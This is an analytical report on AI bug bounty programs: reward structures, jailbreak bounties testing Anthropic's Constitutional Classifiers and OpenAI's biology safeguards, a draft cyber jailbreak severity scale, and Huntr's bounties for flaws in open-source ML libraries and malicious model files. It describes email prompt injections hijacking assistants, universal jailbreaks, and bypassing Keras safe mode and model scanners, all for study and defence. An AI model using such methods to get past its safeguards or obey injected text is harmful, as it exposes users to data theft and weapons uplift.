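One panel now reviews every reward and issues the highest amount available under either the abuse or the security table, so researchers no longer risk losing money by choosing the wrong label for a flaw that fits both. If they donate the reward to charity, Google offers to double it.

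Google separately offers temporary bonuses for products that it wants people to test. In an example from Google's *Bonus Awards Rules*, a 50% bonus adds $500 to a $1,000 reward. Google introduced these bonuses in June 2023 and extended them that September to abuse reports, the category that later included AI findings. It announces the targets and dates in advance, but decides at its discretion whether a bonus applies and how much it pays.

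### Anthropic and Microsoft: prices for new and borrowed code

Anthropic's rewards ran from $100 to $10,000 in May 2026. The rules it published that month distinguish core products from non-core ones, and treat any feature released as a research preview or beta as non-core for its first month. OpenAI does roughly the opposite when it offers campaign bonuses for newly launched features. Early versions usually contain many bugs, and Anthropic may not want to pay full price for ones its own staff are about to find. But customers and attackers can use a preview from the day it comes out, which is a reason to pay extra for early reports.

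Anthropic applies a similar discount to flaws in GitHub Actions, the automated scripts that run when someone changes a project's code. It treats these flaws as non-core unless the researcher can show that they affect a core product, which can take a lot of extra work. A researcher may be able to prove that a script runs an attacker's commands but not that the attack can reach Claude. They may not be allowed to try, since the rules forbid exploiting a flaw further than necessary.

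Researchers earn little for reporting flaws in other companies' software. If Anthropic coordinates a fix that a third party carries out, it may, at its discretion, pay the researcher $100, the same amount it may pay for a report that leads to a documentation change. An AI product depends on a great deal of outside code that Anthropic doesn't control, so this rule will cover some serious flaws that expose Anthropic's customers.

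Anthropic's rules on newly public flaws are hard to reconcile. Under one, Anthropic decides case by case whether to pay for reports of publicly known flaws that have had an official patch for less than seven days. Another excludes widely publicized flaws patched less than 30 days ago, though Anthropic reserves the right to make exceptions. Someone who reports a widely publicized flaw five days after its patch can't tell from the text which rule applies.

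Anthropic also handles reward changes differently from OpenAI. It applies the old policy to vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed before a policy update. This protects researchers if Anthropic cuts its rewards while a report is waiting, but they have no right to an increase.

Under Microsoft's severity ratings, an attack that needs one click from the victim can earn less than one that needs none, even if both give the attacker the same data.

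### What determines the price

Severity makes the largest difference to the reward. For flaws in its standard products, Google pays up to $15,000 for a "rogue action," which changes a victim's data, but at most $100 for denial of service. The product's tier matters much less for the worst flaws, since a rogue action earns only a third more in a flagship product. Excellent, original work can raise a reward by up to half, so researchers who want the most money from Google have more to gain from finding a serious flaw than from improving the write-up.

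These factors are older than the AI programs. Google has run its general security program since November 2010, and an earlier version of its published rules also set rewards by the class of flaw, the importance of the product and the quality of the report. For AI, Google mainly had to decide what counted as a severe result. It chose to base the reward on the effect on the victim, so a researcher who shows that an attacker's email can take over an AI assistant can earn as much as for many conventional break-ins.

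The maximum reward for the same attack depends on the company's approach. If the planted email from the earlier comparison makes an assistant forward its owner's mail to a stranger, Google offers up to $15,000 for the data leak. At launch, OpenAI's safety program offered up to $7,500 for a hijacked agent. At Anthropic, the researcher could earn up to $10,000 if the company attributed the leak to the product's code or permissions, but nothing if it attributed the leak to the model's response.

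OpenAI's lower reward is hard to justify by the harm alone, since leaked email is just as damaging whether the cause is a prompt injection or a missing access check. The company might argue that injections are easier to find and that it would have to pay for many of them. OpenAI can also move a report from its safety program to its security program, where rewards are higher, so a serious enough hijack might earn more than $7,500. But the researcher can't know in advance whether OpenAI will move the report.

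### Why phone flaws cost more

The largest AI rewards are small compared with the largest phone rewards. In 2026, SecurityWeek reported that Google had raised its top Android reward from $1 million to $1.5 million. To earn it, a researcher must break into the Titan M security chip in Google's Pixel phones without any action by the victim, and keep that access over time. The maximum for the same attack without lasting access rose from $500,000 to $750,000. The $1.5 million reward is 50 times the maximum in Google's AI program at launch and nearly nine times OpenAI's maximum with every bonus.

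The difference is also large for stolen data. Google pays up to $375,000 for extracting data from a phone's secure element, a protected chip that stores secrets such as encryption keys. It pays up to $15,000 before bonuses for leaking sensitive data through the AI features in Gmail. A mailbox may well contain more that a thief could use, so the gap probably reflects the difficulty of the attack more than the harm. Breaking a chip designed to withstand skilled, patient attackers may take a team many months, whereas some prompt injections are a few sentences of plain English.

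If this explanation is right, AI rewards should rise as the products become harder to attack. A low reward can be a sign that flaws are still easy to find, because a company couldn't afford to keep paying $1.5 million for something many people could do in an afternoon.

In contrast, Google substantially cut its standard rewards for Chrome flaws in 2026 and said it would put more weight on concrete proof that a bug exists. Google explained that AI had made long write-ups effortless to produce, and that its internal tools could now explain bugs and suggest fixes automatically. It still expects its total payments to rise in 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026).

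### How much have they actually paid?

OpenAI's maximum payment grew fivefold in about three years, but its average payment did not rise similarly. Pringle found a first-day average of $1,287.50 in 2023. About three years later, Quinn reported in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that the average over the previous three months was $590.95. The first day is too small a sample to prove that rewards fell.

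OpenAI almost certainly paid nobody $100,000 during those three months. At the original minimum of $200, it would have had to make at least 255 smaller payments to bring the average down to $590.95. Abdullahi reports in *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* that OpenAI had rewarded 209 submissions by March 2025, and Quinn counted 417 a year later. That leaves only 208 for the entire year, fewer than the 255 needed.

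By the same counts, OpenAI rewarded about as many reports in that year as in the previous two. Higher rewards may have helped, but OpenAI also launched new products and gained many users, which gave researchers more to test. The $590.95 average covers only the most recent three months, so multiplying it by the 417 reports would not give a reliable total.

The Safety Bug Bounty had rewarded two reports within days of its launch, paying an average of $500. That is one-fifteenth of the maximum, but two payments are weak evidence of what the program will eventually pay.

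Google paid more than $430,000 for AI findings between 2023 and October 2025, enough for only 21 payments at the current top base reward of $20,000. McDade reports that Google paid nearly $12 million to 660 researchers across all its reward programs in 2024, or about $18,000 per person. The AI total for roughly two years is less than 4% of that one year's payments. Google's overall payments rose to a record $17.1 million in 2025, according to ThaiCERT.

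The small AI share has several possible causes. Google's AI products are newer than its other software, fewer people may have known how to test them, and the rules confused some researchers until October 2025. Google may also have rejected many AI reports as model behavior. The total alone isn't enough to determine which of these mattered most, and calculating an average payment would require the number of rewarded reports.

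Anthropic's reported total is $550,835, including $199,450 in a single 90-day period. At that pace, it would pay the same total again in about eight months. If no reward exceeded the May 2026 maximum of $10,000, the total covers at least 56 paid reports, but it could also cover thousands of $100 rewards, so any average calculated from these figures would be a guess.

Anthropic's total is larger than Google's total for AI, even though Anthropic's highest reward is lower. Anthropic's security bounty covers conventional flaws in its infrastructure and code, while Google's figure covers AI-related findings and leaves out most of what the company pays for ordinary security bugs. The larger total therefore doesn't mean that Claude has more flaws than Gemini.

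A published maximum also doesn't show how often a company rejects a report or assigns it a lower severity than the researcher expected. OpenAI and Google both keep discretion over the final amount. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* raises the possibility that OpenAI limits what counts in order to spend less, and notes that outsiders can't check because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepted or why. The low averages could come from companies being stingy, or just as easily from a large number of minor bugs. To tell the difference, researchers would need the number of reports at each severity level, the median payment for each level, and the number of valid reports that earned nothing because someone else had sent them first.

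## How do bounties on model safeguards work, and what have they shown?

Safeguard bounties offer selected researchers up to $50,000 for a single jailbreak that makes a model answer a whole list of forbidden questions. Anthropic's published results suggest that its filters make such jailbreaks slow and difficult to find, though not impossible. OpenAI has run biology bounties on three of its models since July 2025 and now has a standing program, but it appears to have published no results from any of them.

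### The usual design

Anthropic announced its bounty for universal jailbreaks in August 2024. Anthropic's head of global affairs, Michael Sellitto, acknowledged in Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* that every deployed model could be jailbroken to some extent. A safeguard bounty avoids paying for every small success by setting a fixed, difficult test.

The company first chooses who may take part. For its 2024 program, Anthropic considered applicants' available time, experience attacking models, and "demonstrated ethical judgment", according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Participants then get a list of forbidden questions, typically about chemical or biological weapons, and look for one method that makes the model answer all of them.

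The bounties focus on finding one jailbreak that works on nearly every question because they assume the dangerous person is someone without scientific training. Such a person can't tell whether a model's chemistry is right, and making a weapon takes many steps, so they would need reliable, detailed answers to nearly all their questions. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes dozens of queries over weeks or months. The company concedes that its protection is weaker if a small amount of help is enough. The bounties share this weakness, since a jailbreak that answers only the two most important questions fails the test.

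Grading is harder than in an ordinary bounty, where it is easy to check whether, for example, a bug exposes a stranger's chat history. Anthropic gives the same questions to a model without safeguards and uses its answers to generate a marking scheme that lists the details a useful answer would contain. An AI grader then counts how many of those details the participant extracted. In Anthropic's tests, an answer passes if it earns at least half the score of the model without safeguards.

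OpenAI keeps the whole exercise confidential: its non-disclosure agreement covers prompts, the model's answers, findings and all communications.

### Anthropic's invited program and public demonstration

The program Anthropic announced in August 2024 tested an early version of its input and output filters, called Constitutional Classifiers. To train them, Anthropic writes a list of allowed and forbidden content and has a model generate many examples of each. In February 2025, the company followed the invite-only program with a week-long public demonstration.

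| | Invited program, results published January 2025 | Public demonstration, February 3–10, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, out of 405 invited | 339 who got past the first question |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Largest single prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Answered every question | Nobody | 4 |
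| Universal jailbreaks | None | 1, plus 1 borderline case |

About 800 people applied to the invited program. Sharma and colleagues counted participants as active if they made at least 15 queries and the filters blocked at least three of them. The estimate of 4,720 hours has a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, and it may be too high because it relies partly on participants' reports of their own hours.

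The participants submitted 113 reports. Nine answered more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard, but none answered all ten. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five. Anthropic still paid $95,000, because the rewards rose with the number of questions answered.

Only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest, so a company could get a very different result by choosing different questions. Sharma and colleagues think that the best reports mostly exploited the grading system and that many answers were less useful than their scores implied.

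Two details make the invited program's result less impressive. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chat service, so it was far too strict to release. One report also appeared at first to be a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a conventional software error that let through up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the filter had flagged an answer. Anthropic treated this as a flaw in the deployment, not the filters. That is reasonable for a study of filters, but an attacker could exploit either kind of flaw. Anthropic now says it recognizes jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities.

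Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the public demonstration, in which anyone could try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. It considered another's borderline because the method needed substantial changes for some questions. HackerOne calls the winners teams, and two people working together found the universal jailbreak.

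Press and company accounts count 339 participants, but the later safeguards report describes these as the people who got past the filters on the first question. The figure excludes anyone who failed at that stage, so the success rate among everyone who tried was probably lower than 4 in 339.

The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automated grader when an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. On a live product, it could have investigated users who kept triggering the filters and then updated them.

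Even with these advantages, each winner needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. After the first seven questions, the eighth alone took at least three more hours of active work. The answers also tended to be worse than an unguarded model's. On the eighth question, successful jailbreaks scored 5.0 on average and the unguarded model scored 7.2. The second question was an exception, with the jailbreaks averaging 4.8 and the unguarded model 4.4, although Anthropic describes the unguarded scores as consistently much higher. The company notes that participants moved on once they had a passing score, so they may have been able to get higher scores.

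### What does it prove when everyone fails?

The invited program's result is easy to overstate. Suppose that each tester had the same chance, p, of finding a universal jailbreak, and that they worked independently. The chance that all 183 would fail is (1 − p)^183. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^183 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/183 ≈ 1.6%

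The 95% upper bound on one tester's chance of success is 1.6%. At that rate, 10,000 attackers similar to the testers would have about 160 successes. The true number could be zero, but a test with 183 people is too small to rule out 160.

The bound depends on several assumptions:

- **The attackers resemble the testers.** Anthropic selected for experience, which probably made its testers better than most attackers. A well-funded group could still be better than the testers, or could work for longer. The invited program's hours average about 26 per active participant, less than the fastest winner of the public demonstration needed.
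- **The testers worked independently.** If many of them tried the same published techniques, 183 failures are worth fewer than 183 separate attempts.
- **The target stays the same.** The bound applies to a prototype that refused 44% of traffic, and a less strict filter may be easier to beat.
- **The software error doesn't count.** If the report that exploited it counts as one success, the upper bound rises to about 2.6%, or 260 successes among 10,000 attackers.

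The public demonstration's result is well within the bound. One universal jailbreak among 339 people is a rate of 0.3%, and four complete sets of answers is a rate of 1.2%. If each tester in the invited program had also had a 0.3% chance of success, there would have been a 58% chance that all 183 failed. At 1.2%, that chance would have been 11%. The comparison is imprecise because the two events used different questions and probably different versions of the filters, but the invited program's failure to find a universal jailbreak was not good evidence that none existed.

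Whether any attacker succeeds may matter more to a defender than how many do, because one person can post a working method for everyone else. To be 95% confident that a group of 10,000 attackers had less than a 5% chance of even one success, Anthropic would need about 580,000 testers who all failed, which is more than any bounty will ever have. A company that wants this kind of assurance also needs ways to notice a jailbreak and respond quickly.

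### Later rounds: bigger prizes and better filters

Anthropic (2025) raised the maximum reward to $25,000 for a program that tested updated filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet until May 18, 2025. On May 22, it moved participants to a new invitation-only program for Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports from people who had found universal jailbreaks for biological threats on social media or other public sites. This gives people a reason to report jailbreaks they couldn't have discovered themselves.

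The safeguards report from the same month gives a reward range of $1,500 to $26,000. By its calculation, a skilled researcher who finds a high-quality universal jailbreak in 50 hours would earn $520 an hour. But most participants find no such jailbreak. Total payments averaged about $20 per estimated hour of work in the invited program and about $15 in the demonstration. The later programs offered higher rewards and may have averaged more, but for a researcher deciding whether to apply, the $15 and $20 averages are a better guide than the $520 figure.

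Anthropic also competes for jailbreaks with buyers who want to use them. It hires companies to watch black markets and says it may raise its rewards if it finds that universal jailbreaks are worth more than the bounty.

By May 2025, the bounty and other tests had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had remedies for all of them. It didn't publish the exact number or say how many came from the bounty. It also published a test of how quickly it could respond to jailbreaks. Researchers took about 16,000 prompts from the invited program, generated variations on the earlier half and trained a new filter on them. Attacks from the later half then succeeded 0.53% of the time, down from 11%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another hour or two, though deployment could take days. The new filter also blocked more harmless material, and its false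 positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

A report can lead to a repair that also stops related attacks, which is a strong argument for safeguard bounties. But Anthropic expected that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks could be available on as many as one day in every five to ten. That is surprisingly high for a protection against weapons of mass destruction. The company thought the remaining risk was acceptable partly because an attacker would need access for weeks and the available jailbreaks would probably make the model's answers worse.

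*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on later bounty rounds, with maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. In the table, a serious jailbreak gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half as much detail as the unguarded model gives, and a universal one gets it to answer all eight.

| Filter system | Queries from testers | Serious jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks |
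|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads the question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap filter first, better filter for suspicious exchanges | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is the most informative. Its filters had the same basic design as the ones nobody beat in the invited program, but were much less strict. Testers found four universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours each. The only universal jailbreak of the second system took 100 hours. A company can learn from successes like these how much work an attack requires, which it can't learn if everyone fails.

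The researchers describe the production system as the most robust of the four because it had the lowest rate of serious jailbreaks per query. That may be true, but the rate is based on only one jailbreak. If the production system were no better than the first one, testers would have found between three and four serious jailbreaks in 198,000 queries on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. This calculation treats the queries as independent, which they aren't, so the uncertainty is probably larger. The evidence that the system is practical is much stronger, because it refused only 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial.

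Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production system without finding a universal jailbreak. By the same reasoning as before, this result is compatible with a rate of up to one per 580 hours of work. The limit from the invited program is tighter because that program had more hours.

There is also direct evidence that a bounty can miss jailbreaks that other attackers find. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak of the third system, but experts working outside the program did, according to a footnote by Cunningham and colleagues. The experts needed substantial effort and automated tools. A government or a well-organized criminal group could have both, so these experts may resemble the most worrying attackers more closely than the bounty participants do.

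Anthropic changed the bounty's rules for the last two systems. It raised rewards for universal jailbreaks and cut them for methods that answered fewer questions. Participants also got a 5% bonus for each additional answer with at least 75% of the unguarded model's detail. This partly fixed a problem with the first program, which didn't reward detail beyond what was needed to pass. Anthropic also gave participants old questions and their marking schemes for practice, and found that this improved the reports.

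Some people may have joined for free access to the model rather than for the bounty, so the researchers left out queries from users whose requests the filters rarely blocked.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has used a similar format but has given fewer details about grading. The table lists the terms from OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), followed by those of the standing program that OpenAI announced on July 9, 2026.

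| Target | Start | Questions | Prize for one universal jailbreak | Other prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | Testing from July 29, 2025 | 10, biology and chemistry | $25,000 for the first | $10,000 for the first team to answer all ten with several prompts |
| GPT-5 | Testing from September 16, 2025 | 10, biology and chemistry | $25,000 for the first | The same $10,000 prize |
| GPT-5.5, only in the Codex desktop app | Applications from April 23, 2026 | 5, biology | $25,000 for the first; $50,000 from July 9 | Discretionary awards for partial success |
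| GPT-5.6 and later models | July 9, 2026, with no end date | Number not announced | $50,000 | Discretionary awards for partial success |

Since GPT-5, OpenAI has also required participants to get their answers "without prompting moderation". This presumably means that a jailbreak fails if it triggers the company's monitoring, even if the model answers every question. This makes the test more realistic, because a real attacker who triggers an alarm may lose their account before getting enough help.

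OpenAI halved the number of questions in the GPT-5.5 bounty from ten to five, which could make the prize much easier to win. If a method had an 80% chance of working on each question independently, it would work on all ten only 11% of the time, but on all five 33% of the time. OpenAI may also have picked harder questions, so nobody outside the program can tell whether the test became easier overall.

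OpenAI also dropped the $10,000 prize for using several prompts. A determined attacker could easily switch methods between questions, so this prize covered a realistic threat. OpenAI might still pay for such a report through its discretionary awards, but researchers can't know how much. Anthropic's sliding scale is more predictable and gives researchers a reason to report a partial method while they keep working on a complete one.

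In the first three bounties, only the first universal jailbreak was certain to earn the main prize. This encourages people to report quickly but gives those who start late or suspect a rival is ahead less reason to take part. OpenAI's announcement of the $50,000 reward no longer limits it to the first winner, and a program without an end date gives researchers time to try each new model.

None of the four announcements includes the number of participants, the hours they spent, or whether anyone won an earlier round. The non-disclosure agreement prevents participants from supplying this information. OpenAI may have doubled the prize because nobody had won it, because too few people had applied, or because it wanted more reports like those it was already getting. Without results, outsiders can't use these bounties as evidence that OpenAI's biology safeguards are strong or weak.

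### Rating cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and it lifted them on June 30 (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Anthropic then opened a program on HackerOne where security researchers can report potential cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Its announcements mention neither a list of questions nor a reward.

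Cybersecurity is hard to cover with a fixed list because the same request can come from an attacker or a defender. Fable 5's filters are meant to block even help with bug bounty hunting, which involves many of the same steps as a real break-in. As a safety margin, they also block many requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak may only unlock help with routine defensive work.

People can agree that someone bypassed a filter and still disagree about whether it matters. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak of the model and that the reported jailbreaks were minor. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) notes that Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, publicly claimed to have broken the model.

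To make such cases easier to compare, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different attacks or targets the same method works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the method into a working attack.
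- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the method.

The sum of the scores determines a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is at level 0 whatever its other scores. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it, for example, if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if there was no quick remedy.

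Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes cases from both ends of the scale. Level 4 includes a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behavior for many kinds of attack, while level 0 includes a harmless demonstration of a common database attack, taken from ordinary tutorials.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how the rating depends on the date. Log4Shell is a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging tool used in a great deal of Java software, and it became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have given an attacker a large capability gain. Finding it today gives no gain, because every scanner already detects it.

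This is a sensible way to measure the harm that one jailbreak adds. It also means that a jailbreak's severity rating can fall just because competitors release more capable models, even if attackers can do more damage than before. Anthropic says its tests showed that several weaker models could find the same flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. On that evidence, the finding that led to the export controls would probably rate at or near level 0.

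If Anthropic ever ties rewards to the scale, the discoverability axis could cause a researcher who kept a method confidential to earn less than one whose method had already leaked. A method that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero on that axis, while a public one gets the full score. It would make more sense to base payments on the other three axes.

Resilient Cyber objects that the companies whose models are under review would own the scale, and recommends moving it to an independent standards group. It also argues that severity depends on where a customer uses the model. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot, and Anthropic's four axes don't account for which of these the attacker has reached.

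## Who pays for flaws in open-source machine learning software?

From August 2023 until June 2026, the best-known payer was Huntr, a platform that paid researchers to report flaws in open-source machine learning software it didn't own. Its parent, a security company, funded the payments. Huntr stopped accepting those reports on June 30, 2026, and no program of similar breadth appears to have replaced it. Researchers can still earn money for showing that a model file can be used to attack the computer that opens it, but they often receive only thanks for reporting flaws in the rest of a library.

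### Software that everyone uses and few people fund

A company that builds an AI product usually relies on free, open-source software for much of it. It might train a model with PyTorch, track its experiments in MLflow, run the finished model on a vLLM server and connect it to other tools with LangChain. In a 2024 survey of Python developers, usage was 60% for PyTorch and 67% for scikit-learn, a library for more traditional machine learning, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025). A flaw in one of these libraries can expose thousands of companies that don't own the code.

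Some of the projects have a company behind them. Google develops TensorFlow, and LangChain is a business as well as a library. Many others depend on volunteers. For *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports*, Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2024) surveyed 90 maintainers, the people who look after a project's code and decide what goes into it. Sixty said their project had no sponsorship or public funding, and 62 had no background in security. Most of these projects were unrelated to machine learning, but small machine learning projects are probably in a similar position.

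Even a report that the maintainer doesn't pay for takes up the maintainer's time. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) quotes an estimate of two to eight unbudgeted hours per report, and says that some projects now receive hundreds at once. At that rate, a hundred reports would take 5 to 20 weeks of full-time work. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) argues that the underlying problem is incentives, because many companies depend on this software but contribute unevenly to the cost of securing it. A bounty that pays only the finder can make this worse, since it brings in more reports without giving maintainers more time to fix the flaws.

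### How Huntr worked

Adam Nygate founded Huntr in 2020 to pay for reports of flaws in open-source software of every kind. By 2022, Huntr was the fifth-largest of the organizations authorized to assign CVE identifiers, according to Protect AI, which sold security tools for machine learning systems. Protect AI bought Huntr in August 2023 and narrowed it to machine learning. It announced a first contest, with a $50,000 reward, on a library from Hugging Face, which hosts models and publishes software for using them.

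In a notice to users that year, Huntr said that Protect AI would fund larger bounties and that its security team would help with triage. A flaw that let an attacker read or change a model or its training data could earn up to ten times the usual amount. Huntr dropped projects that had no connection to AI. It honored bounties on pending reports for those projects only if the reports had been validated by November 30, 2023, so a researcher could lose a reward because a maintainer was slow to validate the report.

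Palo Alto Networks, a much larger security company, bought Huntr in July 2025. Palo Alto Networks' *Adam Nygate* page lists Hugging Face, LlamaIndex and LangChain among the projects that used Huntr as their security partner.

Huntr's *Participation Guidelines* describe the process before the 2026 closure. Researchers tested a copy of the software on their own machines, because Huntr didn't accept attacks on live systems. They then submitted a working proof of concept through a form. Only the researcher, the maintainers and Huntr's administrators could see the report. Huntr invited the maintainer to confirm or reject the flaw, and if nobody answered, Huntr's team decided within 45 days.

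A researcher who reported a confirmed flaw received a bounty and, where applicable, a CVE. Huntr also paid whoever fixed the flaw, usually the maintainer. Companies that run their own bounty programs rarely need to pay separately for fixes, because the engineers who make them are already on salary. By default, Huntr published each report 90 days after submission, though maintainers could ask for a reasonable extension.

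Huntr acknowledged in the guidelines that many maintainers were volunteers working alone or in small teams. It generally respected a maintainer's decision not to issue a CVE, but could overrule them if it considered the flaw a significant risk to many users. When a maintainer did not participate and the report showed no clear real-world impact, Huntr generally marked the report as informative.

### Old kinds of bug in new software

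Many of the flaws researchers found had little to do with machine learning itself. CyberMaterial's *AI Bounty Hunters Uncover ML Threats* (2024) describes a month in which Huntr's members found four severe flaws in MLflow, rated up to the maximum severity score of 10. They also found flaws in Hugging Face software and in ClearML, another tool for managing experiments.

One of the MLflow flaws, CVE-2023-6831, was a path traversal, in which an attacker gives a file path that leads outside the permitted folder. MLflow lets users delete files that their experiments have produced, and an attacker could get past its checks on the path and delete any file on the server. Other software that stores files could have the same bug, but an MLflow server may hold a company's models and the records of how it trained them.

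LangChain had a flaw in the code that saves objects as text and loads them again. A researcher reported it through Huntr on December 4, 2025, and LangChain acknowledged it the next day, according to eWEEK's *LangChain AI Vulnerability Exposes Millions of Apps*. The fix let developers list the kinds of object the loader may create, and it turned off a default setting that loaded secrets, such as passwords, from the computer's environment. LangChain has paid staff, so its quick response is weak evidence of how a volunteer project would have coped.

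The best overall count comes from *Poster* (Ayala and Garcia, 2025), a short conference paper based on 6,427 Huntr reports on both AI and other software. In the AI projects, the most common flaw was path traversal (11.3%), followed by faulty access control (7.6%), denial of service (5.9%), and flaws that let an attacker run operating system commands (5.5%). Ayala and Garcia note that these results don't match the best-known expert list of machine learning security risks.

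The flaws reported to Huntr also look unusually serious. In the AI projects, 72.2% were rated high or critical, compared with 24.6% of all flaws in the US government's National Vulnerability Database in 2022. The true difference is probably smaller, because Huntr's rules filtered out many kinds of minor flaw and researchers hoping for a larger bounty have a reason to exaggerate severity.

Of the AI flaws with a severity rating, 49.5% were still unfixed after Huntr had published them, so attackers could read about a weakness before users could repair it. In the non-AI software, maintainers had fixed 99.7%. Ayala and Garcia interpret the gap as a sign that AI flaws are more complex to patch, but a simpler explanation is that Huntr changed which reports it published. Almost all the non-AI reports date from before Protect AI's changes. In its 2023 notice, Huntr listed as a first goal being able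 to publish reports when a maintainer was uncooperative or unresponsive. If Huntr seldom did so earlier, the older public reports would mostly describe flaws that had already been fixed.

The paper's average review time of 85.7 days may partly reflect Huntr's publication schedule rather than how long anyone spent on a report. The average is very close to Huntr's 90-day publication date, and 81.5% of the AI reports took between one and three months.

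Companies use the National Vulnerability Database to learn about flaws in the software they rely on, but 44.4% of the AI flaws in the paper that had a CVE were missing from it. This was partly because the agency that runs the database had fallen behind in 2024.

### Model files that run code

Some model file formats can hold instructions as well as the numbers that make up most of a trained model, although people tend to think of model files as just data. Python's pickle format, which PyTorch and scikit-learn both use, saves an object together with the steps for rebuilding it, and those steps can include running almost any command. The command runs as the file opens, before anyone uses the model.

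Hugging Face hosts more than 2.1 million models, so an attacker has an easy way to distribute such a file. Digregorio and colleagues cite research that found 91 malicious models there in three months of monitoring. They also cite Protect AI, whose scanner had flagged 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models by April 2025. Many of those issues may have been harmless uses of a risky format.

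Huntr opened a separate program for flaws in model files. Huntr's *New top bounty* offered up to $3,000 for a flaw in most model formats and up to $1,500 for one in pickle. The program covered files that run hidden code as they load and models with deliberately hidden malicious behavior. Huntr aimed to review reports within 45 days, but it didn't promise a CVE or a publication date because the program was in beta.

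The lower price for pickle makes sense, because its documentation already warns users and another malicious pickle file would reveal little new. In a later guide, *Pivoting Archive Slip Bugs into High-Value AI/ML Bounties*, Huntr put .safetensors, .gguf, .keras and .joblib in its high-value group. Including .joblib is odd, since Digregorio and colleagues class it with pickle as a format that can run code by design.

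Huntr also placed a high value on ways to evade its scanners. Hugging Face uses Protect AI's scanner to check the models people upload, so a bounty for evading it helped Protect AI improve its product as well as protect the public. This may explain why a security company paid for flaws in other people's software. It also means the sponsor's products could influence which flaws earned the most.

A flaw in Keras, a library for building neural networks, shows why Huntr's program was useful. A Keras file describes the model's structure in plain text, and the library has a "safe mode" that is supposed to block hidden code. Akçam explains in *Inside CVE-2025-1550* that the text could name an ordinary Python function where Keras expected part of a model, and Keras would run that function while loading the file, even in safe mode. Akçam found the flaw for Huntr's program, and Digregorio and colleagues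 report discovering it too. Keras fixed it by accepting functions only from a short list of trusted sources.

Digregorio and colleagues then got around that fix by using Keras's own internal functions to turn safe mode off. In total, they found six new flaws in Keras and Skops, a library for sharing scikit-learn models safely, each of which let a file run code of the attacker's choice. They also showed that an attacker could upload such files to Hugging Face without its scanners detecting them.

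One of the six led to a disagreement about whether it was a flaw. Keras silently ignored the safe mode setting when it opened files in an older format. Google's open-source security team marked the report "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and said it no longer considered safe mode a security boundary. The team suggested asking the Keras developers directly, and the developers fixed the problem. Google then assigned the flaw a CVE.

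### Praise and complaints

Ayala and colleagues asked maintainers what they thought of reviewing bounty reports, recruiting mainly people who had used Huntr before it narrowed its focus to AI. Of the 51 who listed benefits, 33 mentioned better security for their project. In a second survey, 90 maintainers ranked the benefits, and private reporting came first. Three of the 17 people interviewed said researchers had uncovered old bugs, some in the code for as long as ten years. Several also appreciated that someone else paid the bounties.

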